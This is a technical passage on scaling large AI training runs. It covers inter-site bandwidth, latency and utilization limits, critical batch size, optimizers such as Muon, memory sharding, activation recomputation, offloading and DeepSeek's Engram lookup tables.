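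Splitting the pipeline between the sites would need less bandwidth. The 100 million tokens have 6.4 TB of activations at the boundary, and the backward pass sends the same amount the other way. That requires 43 Tb/s in each direction, a sixth of what the gradients need. A smaller batch would need the same bandwidth, because each step would have fewer tokens but also take less time.

This assumes that each portion crosses only once per pass. If the 100 layers were assigned to the 16 stages in rotation, one layer at a time, each portion would cross about 12 times per pass, six in each direction. The traffic would rise to about 510 Tb/s each way, nearly twice the gradient traffic. The stages would also wait at every crossing unless they had other portions to process.

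### Ten gigawatts over 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through a larger case, a 10 GW run divided among 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites are next to gas power plants with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and a 4,800 km fibre ring connects them. Together they hold about 3.7 million Blackwell GPUs, which train a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, on 2,000 trillion tokens in about 100 days.

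The design has complete copies of the model at every site and exchanges gradients once per step:

- The batch is 1.1 billion tokens, so the run needs 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each.
- The gradients amount to 1.15 petabits at 16 bits per number. Over links of 6 Pb/s in each direction, they take about 190 milliseconds.
- Light needs 24 milliseconds to go around the ring. The exchange therefore takes about 220 milliseconds in total.
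- Even if none of this overlaps with computation, it adds less than 5% to the training time.

Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for laying fibre and $120 million for switches. This is less than 1% of the $90 billion cost of building the data centers, excluding chips. Extra bandwidth adds little to the cost of the fibre, because most of that cost is for digging. Per kilometre, laying the cable costs about $53,000, while the 120 fibre pairs the design needs cost under $7,000.

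The total omits the optical transceivers. At 800 gigabits per second per channel, each link needs 7,500 of them at each end, or 345,000 for the whole ring. If they cost $5,000 each, they would add $1.7 billion, several times Epoch's estimate for everything else but only about 2% of the construction cost.

The time estimate depends heavily on the batch size. Epoch extrapolates its figure of 1.1 billion tokens from a study that found the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens. This is far beyond the batch size of DeepSeek-V3, which used at most 63 million tokens. With the reference run's batch of 100 million tokens, the same cluster would finish a step in about 0.44 seconds, and the exchange would take half as long as the computation. Overlapping the exchange with computation and using faster links could recover much of that time. Meta plans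 links of 16 to 48 Pb/s, so speeds well above 6 Pb/s are feasible, at least between regions of one cluster.

Epoch also assumes very reliable links. In its calculation, only about one packet per exchange needs resending, and the sender resends only that packet. Li and colleagues simulate much higher losses, and their protocol resends more data. The 5% covers only communication between sites, because Epoch treats coordination within each site as solved and assumes an MFU of 30%.

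Nvidia has tested a smaller version of this approach by training a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 km apart. Epoch still expects developers to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough power. A distributed run needs permits in several states and has more links that can fail, and its sites can't easily adopt a future training method that requires more communication. For runs above 10 GW, Epoch expects developers to combine sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

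## How large a synchronous training run can get

Adding chips or sites shortens a synchronous training step only while there is work left to divide among them. In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled the largest synchronous run that could finish within three months. They estimated that chips would start to spend much of their time waiting at about 1e28 FLOP, and that no cluster of any size could complete a run much beyond 1e31 FLOP in that time. The reference run, at 8e27 FLOP, is just below the first figure and far below the second. Both estimates depend heavily on how many tokens a developer can usefully process in one step.

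### What a cluster can divide

The model represents a network as a stack of *L* blocks, each with two weight matrices. A developer can split the work across the batch, the width of the matrices and the experts, but the blocks and the training steps have to run in order.

Splitting work into smaller pieces requires more data movement per operation, so it helps to split it in several ways at once. If network traffic were the only concern, a dense-model run with 16 times as many chips should use twice as many copies of the model, twice as many pipeline stages and four times as much tensor parallelism.

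When bandwidth limits the cluster, utilization falls roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. With the fourth root, 16 times as many chips would run at half the utilization and do eight times as much work. When latency is the limit, adding chips doesn't increase the amount of work done.

### The latency limit

The minimum time per training step limits how large a run can get. Let *t_L* be the minimum time for one matrix multiplication and the data exchange that follows.

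1. A block needs two multiplications in the forward pass and at least two more in sequence in the backward pass. A step therefore takes at least 4*L* × *t_L*. With 100 blocks and 9 microseconds per multiplication, this is 3.6 milliseconds.
2. A dense model with *N* parameters makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute when it trains on about 20*N* tokens, according to a 2022 study known as Chinchilla. At *b* tokens per step, that takes 20*N*/*b* steps.
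3. All the steps have to fit into the training time *t*, so *N* can be at most *b* × *t* / (80 × *L* × *t_L*).
4. Training takes three multiply-accumulates per parameter and token, or 60*N*² in total. Inserting the largest *N* gives

T = (3/320) × (*b*/*L* × *t*/*t_L*)² multiply-accumulates.

With a batch of 4 million tokens and three months of training, *N* is about 400 trillion parameters. The run would take two billion steps and about 2e31 FLOP.

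About half of the 9 microseconds is a delay inside the chip. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that an A100 running Nvidia's standard software took at least 4.5 microseconds to multiply two matrices, even very small ones. The rest is an allowance for network delay. This is optimistic for large groups of chips, because it assumes that the delay of an all-reduce does not grow with the number of participants. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a shorter account of the same work, notes that the delay of one common method grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of servers.

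The limit grows with the square of the batch size, so doubling the batch allows a run four times as large. The larger batch halves the number of steps, which leaves time to train a model with twice as many parameters, and that model also needs twice as many tokens. Halving the latency or the number of blocks has the same effect, as does doubling the training time. A nine-month run could be nine times as large as a three-month run.

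The reference run is a long way from this limit. It has 6.5 million steps and 100 layers, so at 3.6 milliseconds per step the sequential work would take 6.5 hours. Real layers have more sequential operations than the model's blocks, including attention and the exchanges between experts, but even with ten times as many the minimum would be less than three days. If the batch were 4 million tokens instead of 100 million, the same run would have 160 million steps and need at least a week, or 68 days with ten times as many operations per layer.

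Cost would stop a developer long before the latency limit did. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a run of 1e30 FLOP on H100s would cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

### The utilization limit

A cluster at the latency limit would leave most of its chips idle, because only one block would be working on the batch at a time. To keep all of them busy, a pipeline with one block per stage needs about 2*L* portions of the batch. Each stage performs six multiplications per portion, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. This makes 12*L* multiplications per step, three times as many as in the shortest possible step. If each takes a time *τ*, the largest run with busy chips is

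T = (1/960) × (*b*/*L* × *t*/*τ*)² multiply-accumulates.

At 9 microseconds, this is one ninth of the latency limit, or nearly 3e30 FLOP.

Limited bandwidth requires larger pieces, which take longer than 9 microseconds. Suppose a server holds a *d* × *d* piece of a weight matrix and processes *b′* tokens at a time. Its six multiplications take 6 × *d*² × *b′* multiply-accumulates, and it receives about 8 × *d* × *b′* numbers in the tensor-parallel exchanges. The network can keep up only if *d* is at least 4/3 times the server's arithmetic rate divided by the rate at which it receives numbers. Memory sets the minimum for *b′*, because the chips have to read and rewrite the accumulated gradients for every portion of *b′* tokens.

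For a server with eight H100s at 16-bit precision, *d* has to be about 26,400 and *b′* about 590. One such multiplication takes the server 104 microseconds, which lowers the limit to 2e28 FLOP.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph obtained the same figure from a detailed simulation. The simulation models caches, pipeline schedules and the different speeds of links inside and between servers, and searches for the fastest way to divide each run. They set the limit where utilization falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. The limit they found for the older A100 is higher, at 3e28 FLOP, because arithmetic speed increased more than memory and network bandwidth from the A100 to the H100.

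The reference run uses 40% of the compute at which an H100 cluster reaches this limit. This figure assumes that the batch is about 4 million tokens for a model the size of GPT-3 and grows slowly with compute. The formula instead uses a fixed batch, and increasing that batch from 4 million to 100 million tokens would raise the limit 625-fold.

### Faster links, larger racks and shorter numbers

Simulations of hypothetical H100 clusters show the benefit of better hardware. In one cluster, all chips communicate at NVLink speed, however many there are. In another, every delay inside and between chips is a tenth as long, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider close to the best possible with anything like present technology.

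| H100 cluster | Utilization limit, dense model (FLOP) | Utilization limit, sparse model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-GPU servers as sold | 2e28 | 7e28 |
| Delays cut to a tenth | 1e29 | 7e28 |
| NVLink between all chips | 4e29 | 7e29 |
| Both improvements | 5e31 | 1e32 |
| Unlimited network bandwidth and short delays | 9e31 | 6e32 |

Neither improvement achieves much without the other. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph conclude that better interconnects would allow runs at most about 100 times as large, and that further growth has to come from algorithms. In their table, the two improvements together raise the dense limit about 2,500-fold, but they call this combination perhaps unrealistically optimistic. Epoch AI adds that latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant property of Nvidia's chips.

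The 72-GPU racks now in use provide part of the improvement. All the chips in a rack can work on one large piece of a matrix, so they finish it sooner than eight chips could. The table below applies the formula to B300 racks, using the speeds given in earlier sections and keeping the batch at 4 million tokens, the depth at 100 blocks and the training time at three months. "Transfers" includes both network traffic and gradients in memory.

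| System | Shortest time per multiplication | Utilization limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s, 16-bit | 104 µs | 2e28 |
| Eight H100s, 8-bit arithmetic and transfers | 52 µs | 7e28 |
| Eight H100s, 8-bit arithmetic, 16-bit transfers | 416 µs | 1e27 |
| 72 B300s, 16-bit | 9 µs (set by latency) | 3e30 |
| 72 B300s, 8-bit arithmetic, 16-bit transfers | 31 µs | 2e29 |

Lower precision raises the limit only if the transferred numbers shrink as well. If only the arithmetic moves to 8 bits, the chips calculate twice as fast but receive data at the same speed, so each piece of work has to be much larger to keep them busy. The limit then falls to a sixteenth of its former value. Beyond the lower limit, 8-bit arithmetic would still speed up training, but by less than a factor of two.

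The gain from the larger rack is probably smaller than the 140-fold increase in the 16-bit rows. The formula gives an upper bound, and the detailed simulation showed only a twentyfold gain even when all H100s had NVLink. A gain of that size would still put the limit at roughly 4e29 FLOP, about 50 times the size of the reference run.

### The critical batch size

Different texts produce different gradients, and a larger batch averages out more of these differences. Once the average is accurate, adding more tokens to the batch helps little, so the model learns less from each token. Without this limit, larger batches would help more than any of this hardware.

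McCandlish and colleagues expressed this in a formula in 2018. If an extremely large batch would reduce the loss (the prediction error that training minimises) by Δ_max in one step, a batch of *b* reduces it by

Δ = Δ_max / (1 + *b*_noise/*b*).

The noise scale *b*_noise is the variance of per-example gradients, summed over all weights, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. When the batch size *b* is much smaller than *b*_noise, doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step. At the critical batch size, *b* = *b*_noise, a step makes half the greatest possible progress.

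Over a whole run, the choice of batch size trades tokens against steps. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, use two equivalent formulas from the same 2018 work:

tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + *b*/*b*_crit)

steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + *b*_crit/*b*)

At a quarter of the critical batch size, a run needs 25% more tokens than the minimum and five times the minimum number of steps. At the critical size, it needs twice the minimum number of each. At four times the critical size, it needs five times the minimum number of tokens and takes only 37% fewer steps than at the critical size.

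Researchers disagree about how the critical batch size grows. McCandlish and colleagues linked it to the loss, because a better model makes smaller errors and needs more examples to detect them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined this with the Chinchilla results and assumed that the critical batch size grows as the sixth root of compute. DeepSeek fitted a power law in compute with an exponent of 0.33. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that it grows as the number of training tokens to the power of 0.47 and hardly depends on model size. These laws give very different values for the reference run.

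| Law | Batch size for the reference run (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Sixth root of compute, dense model | 23 million |
| Sixth root of compute, with an assumed gain from sparsity | 73 million |
| Training tokens to the power of 0.47 | 210 million |
| Compute to the power of 0.33 | 390 million |

The definitions also differ. Zhang and colleagues call a batch critical when it needs 20% more tokens than the minimum. The older definition uses 100%, so their 210 million would correspond to about a billion under it. DeepSeek's law gives the *optimal* batch size, which, as *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) explains, concerns the model's final performance, whereas the critical size concerns the trade-off between training speed and data.

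The reference run's batch of 100 million tokens is sensible under the data law but not under the sixth-root law. The data law implies that the run would need about 10% more tokens than the minimum. The sixth-root law implies that it would need 2.4 times the minimum even with the gain from sparsity, and more than five times without it, so most of its compute would be wasted.

### Measurements since 2025

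Bergsma and colleagues, at Cerebras, tested the rival laws by training hundreds of models with different sizes, batch sizes and amounts of data. For each batch size, they fitted a curve of loss against training tokens and used it to find how many tokens the model needed to reach a given loss. The critical batch size grew with the number of tokens to the power of 0.46, almost the same exponent as Zhang and colleagues had found with a different training set-up. No single curve relating critical batch size to loss, or to compute, fitted all the results.

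They also explain that earlier work found other laws because data, compute and model quality increase together when developers keep the ratio of tokens to parameters constant, so any of the three can appear to determine the batch size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also finds that the relation between batch size and the number of steps needed to reach a given loss depends on the amount of data but hardly on model size.

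In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size at different points during training. They took saved versions of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and continued training each with several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens. They defined the critical size as the largest batch that kept the loss within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches. The critical size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 4,096 sequences, or 17 million tokens. The curves for the two models were similar.

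In the same experiments, the noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude. The theory behind it assumes plain gradient descent and a loss that curves equally in every direction. But developers normally train language models with Adam, and Merrill and colleagues doubt that the loss curves equally in every direction.

Their results suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them later, a method called batch-size warmup. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 608 billion tokens, starting with 4.2 million tokens per batch and doubling the batch size after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. After a final stage of 50 billion tokens, they compared it with two runs with fixed batch sizes.

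| Batch size (tokens) | Steps saved | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 million throughout | 0% | 2.5486 |
| 4.2 million, rising to 16.8 million | 43% | 2.5433 |
| 16.8 million throughout | 75% | 2.5506 |

Warmup gave the lowest loss, but all three losses are within 0.01 of each other, a difference that Merrill and colleagues treat as a tie in their own measurements. On a separate set of question-answering tasks, the small-batch model did slightly better than the warmup model. The experiment is therefore better evidence that large batches do little harm than that warmup improves the model. In a longer run, the early phase would take up a smaller share of the steps, so warmup would save nearly as many steps as using a large batch throughout.

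The levelling-off matters more for frontier runs. For a run of 2 trillion tokens, about the longest that Merrill and colleagues examined, the data law predicts a critical batch size of 14 million tokens, which agrees well with their measurement. But the law also predicts that the critical size keeps growing as runs get longer. They say it is unclear whether the pattern they observed would produce the square-root growth that others report. If the critical size stayed near 17 million tokens, a batch of 100 million would be about six times too large.

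The evidence favours the data law over the sixth-root law, but only for runs much smaller than the reference run of 650 trillion tokens. One of the larger models that Bergsma and colleagues trained had 3.3 billion parameters and used about 100 billion tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) already uses the data law to choose batch sizes for runs of 1 to 152 billion tokens, with a safety margin of 20%. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports almost no change in loss between batches of 256,000 and 2 million tokens in a run of 10.4 billion tokens, for which the data law gives a batch of about 1.2 million.

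### Muon

A different optimizer may raise the critical batch size. AdamW, the usual version of Adam, adjusts each weight separately. Muon orthogonalises the update to each weight matrix as a whole, so that the update changes the matrix by similar amounts in all directions. *Muon* (2025), a study of the optimizer in sparse models, cites earlier findings that Muon needs 10 to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same loss, and that this advantage persists or grows with batch size. Muon also stores less data per weight than AdamW.

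*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW in larger pre-training runs. When the batch size was increased early in training, Muon reached a lower loss with large batches than AdamW did with smaller ones, and its loss did not spike. AdamW became less efficient or less stable at large batch sizes. The study did not adjust the batch-size schedule to model size, so the same schedule might not suit other models.

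It is harder to say how much larger Muon's critical batch is. Researchers often plot training steps against batch size and look for the bend where larger batches stop helping. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) points out that this bend means little if doubling the batch did not halve the steps before it. Theory does not give a single number either. In *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025), the critical batch size depends on gradient variance and the optimizer's settings.

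Training on 10 to 15% fewer tokens would by itself raise the latency limit by only 11 to 18%. Muon could make a large difference only if it allowed batches several times larger.

### What faster batch growth does to the limits

Epoch AI finds that the utilization limit for H100 clusters rises from 2e28 to 3e30 FLOP under the data law, a more than 100-fold increase with no change in hardware. DeepSeek's law would raise the limit to 3e33 FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic.

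The effect is so large because it compounds. A larger run allows a larger batch, which makes room for a still larger run. If the batch grows faster than the number of layers by a factor of compute to the power *α*, the limit becomes

T = T₀ × (T_fixed/T₀)^(1/(1 − 2*α*)),

where T₀ is a starting point of 3e23 FLOP, about the size of GPT-3's training run, and T_fixed is the limit when batch and depth grow at the same rate. DeepSeek's law implies an *α* of about 0.2. The latency limit then rises from 2e31 to 3e36 FLOP, and a run of that size would use more energy than the world produces in a year.

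The data law implies that the critical batch grows more slowly with compute than DeepSeek's law predicts. At a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute, so the critical batch grows with compute to the power of about 0.24. This exponent is between those of the sixth-root law and DeepSeek's law, which makes 3e30 FLOP the best-supported of the three estimates for H100s.

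### Tokens, experts and layers

Changing the model's other assumptions can raise or lower the limits. Developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller AI model is cheaper to run after training. At a fixed batch size, training on ten times as many tokens per parameter lowers both limits tenfold. If the critical batch size grows with the square root of the number of tokens, larger batches offset part of that reduction.

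The opposite approach is to train a larger model on fewer tokens. This would take fewer steps, but Epoch AI does not expect developers to use it to get past the latency limit because it would gain less capability from the same compute. Bergsma and colleagues find that if training time depends on total arithmetic divided by batch size, small models trained on extra data do better when batches are large. Their 266-million-parameter models trained on 80 tokens per parameter needed less compute and time than 610-million-parameter models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. If only the number of steps matters, as it would near the latency limit, large models trained on less data finish sooner.

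For sparse models, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the number of training tokens grows with total parameters. A model with ten times as many total as active parameters would then have a tenth of the dense model's limit at the same batch size. They also assume that the sparse model's critical batch size is larger by a factor of the square root of ten, which exactly cancels the reduction. They describe this relation between sparsity and critical batch size as unknown.

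The calculation's estimate of expert traffic is also optimistic, because it assumes that each token goes to a single large expert. A model with many small experts sends far more data, and if those experts do not fit within one rack, utilization could fall at scales well below the limits in the tables. The calculation also assumes that chips never fail and that most communication overlaps with computation, but Fernandez and colleagues measured substantial losses on only 2,048 GPUs.

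Making models wider and shallower would relax both limits. Each layer adds another wait to every step, while a wider matrix can be split among more chips before the pieces become too small. Developers have mostly made larger models both wider and deeper. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph fitted a curve to the models in the Chinchilla study and found that the number of layers grew as the number of parameters to the power of 0.27. Depth would therefore grow about eightfold from a model of GPT-3's size, 175 billion parameters, to one of 400 trillion. The batch would grow about thirteenfold under their baseline law, so the effects of greater depth and a larger batch roughly cancel.

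Epoch AI estimates that if developers kept the depth constant while batches continued to grow at that rate, the latency limit would rise by many orders of magnitude. How much model quality would suffer is uncertain. The Chinchilla study did not test whether its models had the best proportions, and in 2024 Epoch AI found little published research on the question. Epoch AI considered larger batches the more plausible remedy. The reference run already assumes a fairly shallow model, with 100 layers. The fitted curve gives about 340 layers for 20 trillion parameters, which would lower both limits by a factor of nearly 12 at the same batch size.

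## Fitting the training state into memory

In mixed-precision training, the chips multiply matrices of 16-bit numbers but update the weights in 32 bits. With Adam, this usually takes 16 bytes per parameter:

- 2 for the weight in the forward and backward passes
- 2 for its gradient
- 4 for a 32-bit master copy of the weight, because many updates are too small to change a 16-bit number
- 8 for Adam's two running averages, at 4 bytes each

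The reference model's 20 trillion parameters therefore need 320 TB. About 1,100 accelerators, which fit in 16 racks of 72, together have that much memory. The whole cluster has 288 PB, 900 times as much.

The run could still exceed its memory because it stores the model 1,000 times. Each copy is spread across 1,024 chips, so each chip holds 19.5 billion parameters. Their training state takes 313 GB, but the chip has only 288 GB. Removing duplicate data across the copies solves this. After that, saving more memory helps only if it allows a faster layout, reduces traffic or gives the chips larger matrices to work on.

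### Sharding the state across copies

Every copy needs the weights for the forward and backward passes, but a single chip can update a given weight for all the copies. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) uses this to remove duplicated training state in three stages. In stage 1, each of *d* copies keeps the master weights and running averages for only 1/*d* of the parameters. Stage 2 also divides the gradients. Stage 3 divides the 16-bit weights too, which makes it the same as fully sharded data parallelism.

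| Arrangement | Bytes per parameter | Reference run, sharded over 8 copies | Reference run, sharded over 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharding | 16 | 313 GB | 313 GB |
| Stage 1 | 4 + 12/*d* | 107 GB | 78 GB |
| Stage 2 | 2 + 14/*d* | 73 GB | 39 GB |
| Stage 3 | 16/*d* | 39 GB | 0.3 GB |

Stage 3 needs another 6 GB per chip for the full weights of the layer in use.

Stage 1 is enough for the reference run. It adds no traffic, because an all-reduce already consists of a reduce-scatter and an all-gather, and the update can happen between the two. Stages 2 and 3 work badly with a pipeline that processes the batch one portion at a time. To avoid storing a running total of all its gradients, a chip would have to send 39 GB after each of the 64 portions, or 2.5 TB per step. That would take 25 seconds over its network port, while the whole step lasts 1.2 seconds.

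Sharding over eight copies saves most of the memory that stage 1 can save. This matters for very large clusters because the chips that share a piece of the state can be close together. Nvidia's Megatron Core software can shard the state within a group of chips and keep duplicates across groups.

Rajbhandari and colleagues trained models with more than 100 billion parameters on 400 GPUs. Throughput grew faster than the number of GPUs, probably because with more GPUs, each one had less state to store and could process more tokens at a time.

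### Activations and the pipeline schedule

Activations take up memory in proportion to the number of tokens in progress. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) gives the number of bytes that a dense layer stores for *T* tokens as

*T* × *h* × (34 + 5*as*/*h*),

where *h* is the width of the layer, *a* the number of attention heads and *s* the length of the text. The second term in the brackets comes from the table of attention scores. For GPT-3, with 96 heads, texts of 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288, it accounts for 80 of 114 bytes, or 70%. Fused attention kernels never store that table, which leaves 34 bytes. In the reference model, this is 1.1 MB per token and layer.

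Pipeline parallelism does not reduce activation memory. Each of *p* stages has only 1/*p* of the layers, but the first stage has to start *p* portions of the batch before the first one comes back for its backward pass. It therefore stores activations for *p* portions, which take as much memory as one portion's activations would on a chip with every layer.

The order of the passes determines how much the first stage stores. The simple schedule runs all *m* forward passes before any backward pass, so the first stage stores *m* portions. The one-forward-one-backward schedule starts each backward pass as early as possible and then frees that portion's memory, so the first stage stores at most *p* portions. Both schedules leave the chips idle for the same share of the time.

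With 64 portions and 16 stages, the reference run would store 10.6 GB of activations per chip under the simple schedule and 2.7 GB under one-forward-one-backward. These figures assume dense layers. A sparse layer keeps separate values for each of a token's experts, so it might store twice as much with eight large experts and five times as much with 64 small ones. Even then, no schedule would need much more than 50 GB, because each copy of the model receives only 100,000 tokens per step.

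The run therefore has room for the more memory-intensive schedules described earlier, which give each expert more tokens at a time or start the gradient exchange sooner.

### Recomputing activations

With full recomputation, a chip keeps only the input to each layer, which takes 2 bytes per number instead of 34, and repeats the layer's forward pass when the backward pass reaches it. This raises the arithmetic by 33%, from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter and token. If arithmetic limits the speed, throughput falls by a quarter. In a sparse model, the chips also have to repeat the expert exchanges. Full recomputation would not be worthwhile for the reference run, since it could use as much computing as 250,000 accelerators provide and would free memory that is not needed.

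Selective recomputation discards only values that take a lot of space and little arithmetic to restore. In *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, Yan and colleagues apply it to DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs. Without any savings, each GPU would need 199.5 GB:

| Component | Memory per GPU |
|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | 36.4 GB |
| Master weights and optimizer values | 32.1 GB |
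| Activations | 131.0 GB |

Recomputing three kinds of operation saves 42.4 GB and adds less than 5% to the arithmetic. Most of the saving, 30.4 GB, comes from a step in DeepSeek's attention that expands a compressed version of each token's values. Normalisation accounts for 8.2 GB and the nonlinear function inside the experts for 3.8 GB.

Swapping the order of two operations saves another 26.3 GB with no overhead. The router gives each chosen expert a weight, and the layer normally multiplies the expert's output by it. The chip then has to store that output until the backward pass to calculate the router's gradient. But if the expert's second matrix has no added constants, the chip can multiply by the router's weight before applying that matrix and get the same result. The gradient then depends only on values that the chip keeps anyway. Storing the inputs to the matrix multiplications in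 8 bits saves about 16 GB more. Yan and colleagues used these and other methods to fit the model into the 80 GB of an H100.

DeepSeek chose what to recompute in even finer detail for its 2026 models. These models use four parallel streams of activations between layers instead of one, which increases both activation memory and the traffic between pipeline stages. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes software that lets developers mark individual arrays for recomputation, then finds the smallest set of operations that can restore each one. DeepSeek recomputes most of the values between layers and all the normalised inputs, but none of the compute-intensive operations. Together with fused kernels and a changed pipeline schedule, this limits the extra time for the added streams to 6.7% of the time of a pipeline stage.

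### Smaller optimizer states

Adam's two running averages can be stored in low precision as long as the chip converts them to 32 bits for the update. Storing them in 16 bits shrinks them from 8 to 4 bytes per parameter, and 8-bit versions of Adam shrink them to about 2. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, Yan and colleagues save 10 to 12 GB per GPU with 16-bit averages, with a negligible effect on training. They keep gradients in 32 bits, so with ordinary Adam the training state takes 18 bytes per parameter before sharding and 6 + 12/*d* bytes with stage 1 sharding. Using 16-bit averages reduces the sharded figure to 6 + 8/*d* bytes.

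Low-rank methods compress the gradient before Adam processes it. For a matrix of *m* × *n* weights, they keep only the part of the gradient that lies along *r* chosen directions. Adam's two running averages and the directions then take 2*rn* + *mr* numbers, whereas the averages for the full gradient take 2*mn*. For an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix with *r* = 1,024, this is 25 million numbers instead of 134 million. The optimizer has to replace the directions from time to time, and each update discards the part of the gradient outside the current ones.

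Muon keeps one running average for each parameter instead of two, which reduces the 16 bytes to 12. But it has to orthogonalise each matrix as a whole, and ordinary sharding cuts matrices at arbitrary points. DeepSeek solved this for its V4 models by assigning whole matrices to chips. For the dense parts of the model, it limits how many chips share the state and gives each at most five matrices. Padding these shares to equal size increases memory use by less than 10%. Any further copies of the model repeat the same update. DeepSeek spreads the experts' matrices over all copies, which requires negligible padding.

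This solution could be slow on a million chips. DeepSeek-V4's version of Muon runs ten rounds of three matrix multiplications, which for a matrix with a shorter side *m* and a longer side *n* takes

10 × (4*m*²*n* + 2*m*³) FLOP.

If the reference model uses eight large experts per token, their matrices measure roughly 20,000 × 32,000. Updating one takes 6.7e14 FLOP, or 0.7 seconds on a chip that sustains 1e15 FLOP/s. The model has only about 31,000 such matrices, so with one chip per matrix, most of the cluster would sit idle for more than half as long as a normal step takes. All the updates together need less than 2% of the step's arithmetic, so splitting each one over many chips would help, but it would add communication. With experts an eighth as wide, updating one matrix would take only 8 milliseconds.

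A smaller optimizer state would save little memory in the reference run, because the master weights and averages take only 0.2 GB per chip when sharded over 1,000 copies of the model. If they were sharded over only eight copies, they would take 29 GB per chip, and storing the averages in 16 bits would save about 10 GB of that.

### Offloading to host memory

Each server also has ordinary DRAM attached to its CPU. The accelerator can send activations there after the forward pass and fetch them back just before the backward pass needs them. If these transfers happen while the chip computes, they add almost no time.

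The link speed needed for offloading depends on the width of the layers. In the forward pass, a dense layer does 24*h*² FLOP per token and stores 34*h* bytes, or about 0.7*h* FLOP per byte. A chip that sustains 1e15 FLOP/s on layers 7,168 numbers wide would need a link of about 200 GB/s to offload everything, or 12 GB/s to offload only the input to each layer. Software therefore offloads values that take a lot of compute to regenerate and recomputes those that take little.

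For DeepSeek-V3, Yan and colleagues used offloading to reduce memory use from 169 to 151 GB per GPU, and lost 1.6% of throughput. Offloading can also save more memory than full recomputation in a deep network, because full recomputation keeps the inputs of all layers on the accelerator, while offloading needs room for about one layer at a time.

Optimizer values are easier to offload because the chips use them only once per step. On GB200s, which have a fast link between CPU and GPU, offloading them freed 15 to 20 GB per GPU and added 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per step. At the throughput Yan and colleagues report for 256 GB200s, a step took about 33 seconds, so offloading lengthened it by less than 1%. The reference run would have only 0.2 GB per chip to offload.

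### Lookup tables outside the network

Some of a model's parameters could be stored outside HBM if the system could determine in advance which ones it would need. In a mixture-of-experts layer it can't, because the router chooses experts from a token's activations just before the layer runs. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), Cheng, Tian and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University propose Engram, a module whose parameters can be fetched ahead of use.

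Engram is a large table of learned vectors for short sequences of tokens, such as the parts of a name or a stock phrase:

1. The software maps equivalent tokens, such as "Apple" and "apple", to one number. This reduces the vocabulary by 23%.
2. It takes the last two and the last three tokens at each position and uses several hash functions to turn each sequence into row numbers in the tables. Different sequences sometimes share a row, but rarely under every hash function.
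3. The module joins the vectors from these rows and compares the result with the token's current activations. From this it calculates a number between 0 and 1, which reduces the effect of vectors that do not fit the context.
4. It adds the result to the activations, and the layer continues as usual.

The row numbers depend only on the text, so the software can calculate them before the network runs. A larger table adds almost no arithmetic, because the network still reads the same number of rows for each token.

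Cheng and colleagues tested how to divide a fixed number of parameters between experts and tables. They used models with 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters, a tenth of which were active for each token. The loss was lowest when the tables held 20 to 25% of the inactive parameters. They then trained larger models, each with 3.8 billion active parameters, on 262 billion tokens.

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters in tables | Validation loss | Knowledge test (MMLU) | Reasoning test (BBH) |
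|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 26.7 billion | none | 1.634 | 57.4% | 50.9% |
| Engram-27B | 26.7 billion | 5.7 billion | 1.622 | 60.4% | 55.9% |
| Engram-40B | 39.5 billion | 18.5 billion | 1.610 | 60.6% | 57.5% |

The model with 5.7 billion parameters in tables outperformed the one with only experts, at the same total size and amount of arithmetic. When Cheng and colleagues switched the tables off after training, the model kept 29 to 44% of its scores on factual questions but 81 to 93% on reading comprehension. The tables therefore hold much of the model's factual knowledge. The larger tables lowered the loss further, although scores on a few tests fell slightly.

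These results concern the quality of the trained models. The evidence that the tables can sit outside HBM comes from inference. Cheng and colleagues added a 100-billion-parameter table to two dense models, placed it in host memory and fetched its rows while the first layer was computing. Throughput fell by 1.9% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Neither model had experts, so the fetches did not compete with expert exchanges.

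In training, the tables stay on the accelerators, each of which holds a share of the rows. The accelerators fetch rows from one another with an all-to-all and send the gradients back the same way. Training is harder than inference because the optimizer also has to update the tables and store running averages for them.

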